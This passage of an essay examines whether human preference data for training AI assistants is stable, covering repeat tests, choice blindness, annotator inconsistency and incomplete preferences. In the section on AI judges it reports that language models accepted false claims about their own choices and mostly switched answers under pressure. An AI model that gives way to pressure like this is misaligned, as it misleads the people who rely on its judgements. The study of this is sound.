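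Failing the test does not prove that people lack a stable preference, either. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) summarises a dispute in which Converse attributed unstable answers to people's vague thinking and the political scientist Christopher Achen attributed them to vague questions. Achen thought that most people had stable attitudes and that the surveys measured them with a lot of error. Suppose that opinion is evenly divided, and everyone has a real opinion but reports the wrong side 23% of the time. Then 65% of people again repeat their answer, and the pattern over three interviews is the same as with the coin-flippers. Separating the two explanations would take a fourth interview. Converse also argued that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same questions. This suggests that the wording was clear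 enough for people who cared, although they may also have found it easier to guess what a vague question meant.

In a small repeat test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies to their own ChatGPT queries, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". This difference could be chance, given so few comparisons, but the measured view predicts a difference like this because people reverse close choices more often under the Bradley–Terry model. People who pick the reply they really prefer 80% of the time would be expected to make the same choice twice in 68% of comparisons.

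Some judgements are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of replies were on a five-point scale and rated some pairs again after a delay. None of the repeat ratings moved by more than one point. But judging how similar two replies are involves fewer competing considerations than judging which is better.

### Changing the wording or the order

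A researcher can also reword a question without changing its substance, as in the lung cancer study of survival and death rates. The hard part is deciding whether two versions ask the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give an example of a pair that does and a pair that doesn't. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" ask the same thing, but "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" do not, because someone could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

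Changing the order of the options is easier, because nobody needs to judge whether the content is still the same. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

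An annotator who always picks the reply on the left would pass a repeat test if the replies stayed in the same places, but fail if they were swapped. Data collectors can randomise the order so that this habit favours neither reply on average, but that does not reveal which judgements came from the habit.

### Asking related questions

An assistant could ask the woman whether she would move for a promotion, for a single year, or to a city two hours away. If she cares a lot about being near her family, her answers should form a pattern, whereas random answers would not.

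Averaging answers to related questions also reduces the effect of chance errors. If the errors are independent, the typical error in an average of 16 answers is a quarter of the typical error in a single answer. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many survey questions on the same broad issue and argued that voters had seemed incoherent largely because of measurement error in individual questions. This is good evidence that many people have stable broad concerns, but weaker evidence that they have a stable preference on each particular question, which is what an assistant needs to know when someone is deciding about one job.

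The lack of a pattern can also be misleading. In one of the surveys Converse used, researchers asked politically sophisticated people whether segregated schools should receive federal aid. Some said no because they opposed federal aid to any school. Their answers might not fit with their other answers about race, but they had a clear opinion based on a principle the researchers had not meant to ask about.

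### Checking that people read the question alike

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in everyone who answers it, whereas procedure invariance concerns a single person's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Each could pass every test described so far by applying their own meaning consistently.

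Psychologists use a method called differential item functioning to find questions that different groups may interpret differently. They match people from different groups who score alike on a whole set of questions, then check whether the groups still answer one question differently. For example, if two groups of annotators rate replies alike on accuracy, tone and completeness but differently on helpfulness, they may mean different things by "helpful". Researchers can also interview annotators about how they understood the instructions.

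If annotators disagree because they want different things from an assistant, the developer might train it to adapt to different users. If they only disagree about what "helpful" means, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

One person's reading of a question can change too. Zaller and Feldman studied a survey that asked the same people about three policies in May and June 1987, and also asked what was going through their minds. Over the two interviews, about two thirds gave at least one reason on each side of a typical issue. Zaller and Feldman concluded that people often understood the same question differently on different occasions, and so in effect answered different questions.

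### Inconsistent ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two datasets from AI research, both of which used scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were. Preference datasets rarely repeat items on purpose, so the researchers used software that compares the meaning of texts to find similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

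These percentages may include pairs in which people did not contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the others, the person may have thought one reply was better. The result also depends on which pairs the researchers count. In an appendix, they apply the same similarity threshold to a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and find 55% inconsistent.

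The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful. They judged the other three pairs equivalent, but 29% of the annotators' paired scores on those differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. In one of these three pairs, both prompts asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored them 100 and 0, and on average people scored one version 15 points higher than the other. Averaging more ratings would not remove this difference, because the wording shifted people's scores in the same direction. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone else might think one of the two requests really was more dangerous.

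#### Sorting the repeated items

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM cases in which someone had scored exactly the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, with differences of 15 to 90 points, which they sorted into four types:

| Type | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: nothing in the content to have a preference about | 25 | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
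| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge the reply | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

It is hard to think of a preference that would lead someone to score the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers chose all 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the finding that 57% of them were non-attitudes doesn't show what share of all the annotations were.

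Ghafouri and colleagues also assigned the types themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Because they used the content to choose the type, the close match between the two is partly a result of their method, though they treat it as evidence that their categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

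#### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall verdicts in PluriHarms. Here they measured inconsistency differently, by grouping prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than using repeated or equivalent prompts. They compared how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme with how much random sets of the same person's scores varied. The half of the annotators who varied less by this measure gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

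They then simulated panels of five annotators, with a score of 50 as the threshold for calling a prompt harmful. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they count 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half served on the panels and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%. The published 18.6% appears to combine the two counts.

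The choice of annotators clearly affects the verdicts, but it is less clear that the filter removes noise. An annotator who carefully distinguishes mild from serious privacy requests will have more varied scores within that theme than one who scores them all 80, so the measure can count careful judgement as inconsistency. The filter also removes people who are more lenient on average, and nothing in the data shows that the stricter annotators are right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

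### Choice blindness

Another test of a preference is whether people recognise their own choice. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In later experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

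Wu adapted the experiment to AI feedback. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After some of the choices, a new page showed the reply they had selected and asked them to justify it, but four times per person it showed the reply they had rejected instead. The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never noticed one.

One interpretation is that the annotators had no real preference. Their written justifications suggest a more mixed picture. Wu used language models to trace each justification to one of the two replies:

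- 18 objected to the swap.
- 69 described features of the reply the person had originally chosen.
- 42 described features of the swapped reply.
- 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it".

Of the 111 undetected cases with traceable content, 62% still matched the original choice. These annotators apparently remembered something about why they had chosen a reply, even though they did not object when the page showed them a different one. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also showed only one reply, so annotators could not compare it with the other.

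The experiment therefore shows that people often miss a mistake in the record of their choice, and that some will defend a choice they did not make. It does not show that 91% of the annotators' choices were arbitrary, because nobody asked them to repeat the comparisons. They made their choices before the swap, and ordinary data collection involves no swap. The result is more relevant to an assistant that tells the woman "you said you would rather stay" and takes her silence as confirmation.

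#### AI judges

Developers sometimes use language models instead of people to compare replies. Wu tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose one reply from each pair and explained why, and the experimenter then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

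The models could still see their earlier answers, so they may have caught the error only by checking the text. When Wu had them give their first choice without an explanation, acceptance of the error increased significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always caught the error.

Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the experimenter reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with valid data, the median rate of switching was 91.4%, even though the models had been told correctly which reply they chose.

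An AI judge that never changes its answer might still be inaccurate. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model repeated its own annotations of research articles more reliably than human annotators did, but warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time.

#### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In the third experiment, Wu reversed some of the recorded choices in a large set of human comparisons to measure the effect of wrong labels. Wu then trained two sizes of reward model on the altered data and measured the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies. Reversing 16% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the chosen reply higher, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels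 reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

In the Bradley–Terry model, randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels shrinks the fitted gap between two replies but does not change which one ranks higher. Suppose people choose reply A over reply B 80% of the time. If 16% of the labels are reversed at random, A still wins in about 70% of the records, but the fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 0.87. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of information about the strength of preferences.

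Real models have limited data, so reversed labels change some of their rankings. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Reversing 30% of the labels at random changed about 20% of the rankings, but reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps between the two options changed 40%. People's answers also tend to be least stable on these close comparisons.

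Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies. With half the labels reversed, the labels contained no information, so the models' picks were no better than random. But the scores they gave their picks kept rising as the number of replies grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen an improvement.

All of this describes what would happen if the labels were wrong. Wu did not measure how many labels in real datasets are wrong, and the 91% is not an estimate of that.

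### Are noise models or attention checks enough?

Some researchers may argue that better statistics can deal with inconsistent answers. A developer can extend the Bradley–Terry model to give each annotator a separate error rate, or add a term for the effect of a reply appearing on the left. The second method handles position well if the developer randomises the order of the replies and records it.

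The model estimates a gap of zero both for someone who finds two replies equally good and for someone with no opinion about them, because both people will choose each reply half the time. But the first person would be content with either reply, while the second might form a strong opinion after some thought. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should leave out non-attitudes, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, and correct the instructions if annotators have misunderstood them.

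If annotators answer each question only once, a richer model may not be able to distinguish an annotator who makes many mistakes from one with unusual preferences. Repeating questions helps to separate the two, so a developer who wants to use the richer model still has a reason to run the consistency tests.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence against another reply, that inconsistent annotators are just not paying attention and that attention checks will remove them. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and analysed the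 404 remaining people who completed at least three sessions.

These people still changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time on average. They changed more often when the choice involved more trade-offs, and somewhat more often if they tended to take longer to answer, which would be surprising if rushing were the cause. Someone can read a question carefully enough to pass an attention check and still have no settled answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators' age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted their measure of inconsistency, so screening people by background is unlikely to help.

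### A small test plan

Suppose a data collector has 20 annotators, who will each compare 300 pairs of replies over two sessions a few days apart. Adding 60 comparisons to each person's second session would increase the number of judgements by 20%. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest spending an extra 15–25% on checks of this kind for important datasets. The collector could proceed as follows:

1. Let annotators answer "no preference" or "cannot judge", and record who made each judgement, when, and which reply was on the left.
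2. In the second session, show each annotator 20 pairs from the first session exactly as before. Include a few in which one reply is plainly wrong, to see how consistent attentive people can be.
3. Show another 20 earlier pairs with the replies in opposite positions.
4. Show another 20 with a reworded question, such as "Which reply assists the user more effectively?" instead of "Which reply is more helpful?"
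5. Among the original 300 pairs, include ten that involve the same trade-off, such as frankness against reassurance, and check whether each person's answers form a pattern.
6. Interview ten annotators from different backgrounds about what they took "helpful" to mean.

The exact repeats provide a baseline for the other two sets. If annotators make the same choice in 75% of the exact repeats and 74% of the reversed pairs, order hardly matters. If the rate for reversed pairs is only 55%, many of the judgements depend on order. With 400 comparisons of each kind, a difference of less than about six points could be due to chance.

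The collector should not use these results to dismiss individual annotators, because 20 repeats are too few. Someone who would repeat 75% of their choices in the long run will repeat 12 or fewer out of 20 about one time in ten. The results are more useful for finding the kinds of question that many people answer inconsistently. The collector could then train one reward model on all the judgements and another without those questions, and compare how well each predicts the choices of new annotators.

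## What unstable answers show about a true preference

Consistency tests can show that someone's answers change, but not what the changes mean. Suppose the assistant asks the woman with the job offer six times over two weeks whether she would rather stay or go. She says "stay" four times and "go" twice, both times just after the assistant has asked about her career. This record has at least five possible explanations, and the assistant's next step should depend on which is right.

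### Noise around a true scale

She may have a fixed preference that she sometimes misreports. Under the Bradley–Terry model, four answers out of six for staying correspond to a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, in favour of staying. Six answers are too few for a good estimate, but more would improve it. This account needs few assumptions and explains why averages of many answers tend to be steadier than single answers.

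Random errors should also cancel out. If an experimenter splits people into two groups at random and asks each group in a different way, individual answers may be far off, but the typical answers should agree. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which the typical answers differed. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler let some students choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and then offered to buy it back for the same sums. Every student would leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. One explanation is that people feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one.

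Someone who believes in a true scale can reply that each question adds its own bias as well as noise. Suppose the typical student's true value for the mug is *v*, selling adds a bias *s* and choosing adds a bias *c*. Then

*v* + *s* = 7.12 and *v* + *c* = 3.12.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *s* − *c* = 4.00, but *v* could be anything. The mug was worth $3.12 if the choosers were accurate, $7.12 if the sellers were accurate, and $5.12 if the two biases were equal and opposite. Testing more students would make the two medians more precise but would not show which of these values is right.

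The mug experiment and the lopsided preference reversals in Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling studies are therefore evidence against pure noise. But if we allow each question its own bias, the same data can't rule out a true scale or show what it is. The woman's answers have the same problem, since talking about her career may have distorted two of them or reminded her of something she neglected in the other four.

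### Discovered preferences

Perhaps she has a true preference but does not know it yet. Charles Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, called this the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Plott was one of the two economists who had set out to discredit preference reversals and found them anyway. In an earlier article, *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he accepted that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, and said that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. His hypothesis makes those rejections less damaging to the theory, since many of the tests used people who were new to the task.

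This account plausibly fits the woman's situation. If she has never lived far from her family, she may not know how much she would miss them. Her first answers would then be poor evidence, and the assistant should give more weight to what she says after a month in the other city.

#### Do preferences settle with practice?

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, looked for this kind of learning using unpleasant noises, which nobody had practised choosing between. Each sound had a loudness, a length and a number of points, and the points determined most of a student's pay. The 84 students began with 20 practice trials of one of four kinds. One group only read descriptions of sounds, and a second also heard them. A third made easy choices, in which one sound was worth fewer points than the other but was otherwise identical. The fourth made hard choices, in which the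 sound worth more points was usually louder.

All the students then chose between every pair of ten new sounds, making 45 choices, and heard the sound they picked each time. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten sounds to show how much they liked each one. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a student's choices contradicted these final ratings. Among students who had heard sounds during practice without choosing, contradictions fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine.

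Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that facing real trade-offs stabilises preferences fastest. The evidence is weaker than their wording suggests, because none of the planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in total contradictions. The results showed more clearly that students who had practised on easy choices were significantly more confident in their later choices than those who had practised on hard ones, although they were no more consistent. An assistant that starts with easy questions, such as whether the woman would like a higher salary, could make her feel surer of her preference without helping her form one.

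In another experiment, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens in the study. As they went on, they chose faster and became more certain about how much price, power and capacity mattered to them. Their choices contradicted their final ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would have contradicted the ratings about 67% of the time, so even the later choices were still quite unstable.

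These results fit the discovery hypothesis, but they would also fit people who make up a preference and then stick to it. The final ratings do not show that each student had the preference at the start. A better test would give people different arbitrary starting points and check whether practice brings their answers together.

#### Coherent arbitrariness

In the first test of this kind in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, they said whether they would buy it for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the sales were real. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered an average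 of $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

The second experiment let people experience what they were pricing. The researchers played a harsh 30-second noise to 132 people and asked some whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. After each answer the computer drew a price at random. If it was higher than the person's own price, the person heard the noise and received the computer's price, so nobody could gain by misstating their lowest price. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. Ariely and colleagues report that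 the effect did not shrink with experience.

Their explanation is that people begin with a range of acceptable prices and use their first decision as a precedent. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If she agrees to buy the ordinary wine at $25, she must value the rare one at more than $25 to stay consistent. Anyone who remembers all her earlier choices and keeps to them will never contradict herself, even if the first choice was arbitrary. A record of choices with no cycles, which Afriat proved is enough to construct a utility function, may therefore show only that the person remembers her earlier choices.

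Later research suggests that the effect is real but smaller than early studies reported. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of how arbitrary numbers affect the prices people name and found a moderate effect overall. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that arbitrary numbers reliably affect people's estimates of facts, but that studies of preferences have given inconsistent results.

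The experiments also cast more doubt on the prices people state than on their preferences. The students largely agreed on the order of similar products, regardless of their social security numbers. Some of these orderings are not very informative, since a person can prefer a wine described as better without having settled tastes. The woman, by contrast, has to compare two very different lives, neither of which is plainly better. The discovery hypothesis may be right about her dislike of commuting, which a week's trial could reveal, but wrong about how much money her family is worth to her.

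Experience does not always reveal whether something is good or bad. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample. Experience can also change what people want. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish learning what one likes from acquiring a taste, as when people who began with light, sweet beers come to prefer bitter ones. If the woman moves and enjoys the city after a year, she may have discovered that she always preferred that kind of life or come to prefer it by living there.

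### Purified preferences

An assistant could also try to identify and remove the woman's mistakes, which economists call preference purification. Infante and colleagues describe its aim as reconstructing what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, use a similar standard when they say that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement.

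Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers are inconsistent. The method fits a model to the answers that allows for two common tendencies, misjudging probabilities and giving extra weight to losses. The doctor then removes both tendencies from the model and uses what is left to choose. The AI models that infer a person's biases and preferences together work in much the same way.

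Purification works well when there is an independent standard for what counts as a mistake. Some energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. We can reasonably assume they would rather pay less. Likewise, if the woman has misread the salary in the offer, the assistant should correct her and discount her earlier answers.

#### The inner rational agent

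Infante and colleagues ask what the correction would leave when there is no such standard. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner should choose what Joe really prefers.

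SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can't determine from these facts alone how much enjoyment to give up for better health, and greater intelligence wouldn't settle the question. Suppose his reasoning leaves it open and he still feels inclined to take whatever is at the front. He can follow that inclination without breaking any rule of good reasoning, so his choices can vary with the position of the food, just as Joe's do.

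Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an inner rational agent who reasons perfectly and has a complete set of preferences, but is trapped inside a shell of human psychology. They object that nobody has explained how this agent forms its preferences. Kahneman had made the related point in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

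Someone who favours purification can drop the idea of an inner agent and define purified preferences as the ones a person would have if all their attitudes were consistent. This is a better account, but there is usually more than one way to make a person's attitudes consistent. A student could value the mug at $3.12 in every situation, or at $7.12 in every situation, and be consistent either way.

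#### Correcting one's own mistakes

The statistician Leonard Savage once found an inconsistency in his own choices and used an argument to resolve it. The economist Maurice Allais had presented him with two choices between gambles. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
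|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

The last column makes no difference to either choice, because the two gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12–100. Without that column, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must therefore also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Savage still felt drawn to his original answers, but he decided that the last 89 tickets were irrelevant.

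This shows that people can recognise a mistake on reflection and want to correct it. But Savage had already accepted the theory, and someone who cares about the certainty of Gamble 1 might look at the same table and keep both answers. The theory also does not determine which answer to change, so an assistant that corrected Savage's choices without asking him would have had to decide whether he wanted the safer gambles or the larger prizes.

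### Stable values and changing preferences

The explanations so far all assume that the woman has a single true preference between staying and going. But if she constructs it from more basic values, as Fischhoff and his co-authors thought, her concern for her family and her career could be perfectly stable while her preference changes. Suppose that she rates staying 9 out of 10 for family and 4 for career, and going 5 for family and 8 for career. If *w* is the weight she gives to family, and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to career, then

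- staying scores 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*)
- going scores 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*).

Staying scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.5. With a weight of 0.55 it leads by 6.75 to 6.35, and with a weight of 0.45 it trails by 6.25 to 6.65. If a question about her career moves the weight from one of these values to the other, her answer changes even though all four ratings stay the same.

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson suggest how a question could affect the preference a person reports. They argue that people facing a choice search their memory for reasons, rather than building a preference from nothing or consulting a permanent list. People usually look for one kind of reason first, such as what is good about an option, and recalling those reasons makes competing ones temporarily harder to recall. In an experiment by Stephen Hoch, people listed reasons to buy a product and reasons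 not to. They produced more reasons for whichever list came first, and those who began with reasons to buy were more likely to predict that they would buy it.

The effect depends on timing. When Hoch put a delay between the lists and the prediction, the second list had more influence. A neutral order is therefore hard to find, but an assistant can vary the order and leave time between conversations. Questions can also have lasting effects. Weber and Johnson cite research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months.

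*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this kind of evidence that a value such as honesty or health explains why one option is better, while a preference does not. It suggests modelling decisions in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as the situation allows, and then acts. A reward model trained on choices has data only on the final act. If the woman's parents decided to move to the other city, a model of her past choices would have no basis for changing its prediction, but an assistant that knew why she wanted to stay would recognise that her reason no longer applied.

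Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence about a person's values and reasons, and argue that an AI system should not make satisfying preferences its goal. They accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They say a general assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, including when a person's preferences conflict or change, or when the person has none. People would have to negotiate and agree on those standards.

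This is a convincing account of why preferences generalise badly, but it does not settle what the assistant should recommend to the woman. Her ratings for family and career support either choice, depending on how she weighs them, and she may not have a weighting until she decides. The proposal also gives the assistant more room for interpretation, since it could infer that she values independence and then treat her repeated statement that she wants to stay as a failure to live up to her own values. Preferences are a crude measure, but a person can check whether an assistant has followed her stated preference much more easily than whether it has understood her values.

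### Options with no ranking

The remaining possibility is that she has no preference to report, because she accepts a range of weights rather than a single one. Perhaps anything from 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable to her, and staying is better at one end of this range while going is better at the other. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a "preferential gap" when a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy with a severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country with no political freedom.

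A gap in someone's preferences is different from indifference, and a small improvement to one option can tell them apart. Suppose the employer adds a modest bonus, which raises the career score for going from 8 to 8.5. If the woman had been indifferent, she should now prefer going. But with a weight of 0.6 on family, staying still scores higher, 7.0 to 6.4, and with a weight of 0.4, going with the bonus scores higher, 7.1 to 6.0. She clearly prefers going with the bonus to going without it, but she still cannot rank either against staying.

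No single scale can represent this, because if staying and going had the same score, going with the bonus would have to score higher than both. A model can represent it by keeping the whole range of acceptable weights and ranking one option above another only when it scores higher at every weight in the range. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several similar methods, including utilities given as intervals and rewards made up of several numbers.

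Some philosophers argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose the woman has accepted the job with the bonus. She doesn't prefer it to staying, so she might agree to give it up and stay. She doesn't prefer staying to the job without the bonus either, so she might then agree to take the job back without it. She would have lost the bonus and gained nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she could still give up the job to stay, but she would refuse to take it back without the bonus.

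They also cite two experimental studies as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete. But a gap in someone's preferences may close. The woman might think for another week and decide that her family matters more, and an assistant that had told her the options could not be compared might have discouraged her from thinking further. A gap is a reason for the assistant not to pretend that it knows the better option, but she still has to decide, because if she never answers the employer, she stays.

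The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI system that ranks every option could steer people towards particular careers before they have formed any preference among those careers. A reward model always scores one option higher, so an assistant that acted on the scores would do this by default.

### Five kinds of advice

The woman's six answers would lead an assistant to act differently under each explanation:

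| What her answers reflect | What the assistant should do | How this could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed preference with random errors | Ask more questions in varied orders and recommend the more frequent answer | The average may depend on which topics the questions raise |
| A preference she has yet to discover | Suggest a trial, such as a month working in the other city | The trial may change what she wants |
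| A preference hidden by mistakes | Correct errors of fact and give less weight to distorted answers | The assistant must decide which answers are distorted |
| Stable values and an unsettled trade-off | Ask why each option appeals, and look for one that serves both values, such as working remotely | The assistant may misread her values or overrule her with them |
| No ranking between the options | Explain that her answers do not settle the question, and avoid steering her | She may give up before she has thought it through |

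Suppose the employer wants an answer tonight, and she has authorised the assistant to send it. An assistant that assumes random errors would decline the job, because she chose to stay in four of her six answers. One that looks for hidden mistakes could discard the two answers that followed questions about her career and decline with more confidence. But it could also accept the job, reasoning that those two were the only answers she gave after thinking about her work. Under each of the other three explanations, the assistant has a reason to ask for more time or return the decision to her.

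### What evidence can and cannot settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. If the assistant asks the woman about family first on some days and career first on others, random errors alone should produce about the same share of each answer under both orders. A consistent difference would count against pure noise and in favour of something like Weber and Johnson's account. If she is discovering a preference, the difference should shrink as she gains experience. Adding a small bonus to one option can help to distinguish a gap in her preferences from indifference, because the bonus should decide the choice if she is indifferent. Such tests work best on groups of people or on recurring decisions, but she will decide about this job only once. The assistant may have to rely on what researchers have learned from other people facing similar choices.

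When two reasonable ways of asking give different answers, more data would not show which answer is correct. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, regardless of when it would arrive. The experiment shows that hunger affects the choice, but not whether a worker should have an apple or a chocolate bar.

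Someone has to decide which answers count. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds the same division among economists. Some infer what is good for people by requiring their preferences not to vary with context, and others rely on consumer sovereignty. An assistant could leave the decision to the woman by showing her both sets of answers and asking which she stands by. Her reply might also depend on how the assistant asks, so it would not reveal a true preference free of influence, but she would be able to reject the assistant's interpretation.

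The assistant may sometimes have good reason to disagree with her. Infante and colleagues compare purification to a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's diet, but the child is not mistaken about wanting chocolate. If the assistant thinks the woman would be happier in the other city, it can tell her so and explain why, but it should not present this opinion as her own preference with the errors removed.

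## Inferring a person's values from conversations with an AI

The woman with the job offer has probably told her assistant a lot already. Over several months, she may have mentioned her mother's operation, complained about her manager and asked for help booking flights. She was not answering a question about whether to stay or go, so the wording of such a question cannot have influenced what she said. People in conversation also often explain why they did something, which a record of their choices does not show. If her values are steadier than her preferences, an assistant might learn more from these conversations than from asking her the same question a seventh time.

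### From transcript to value profile

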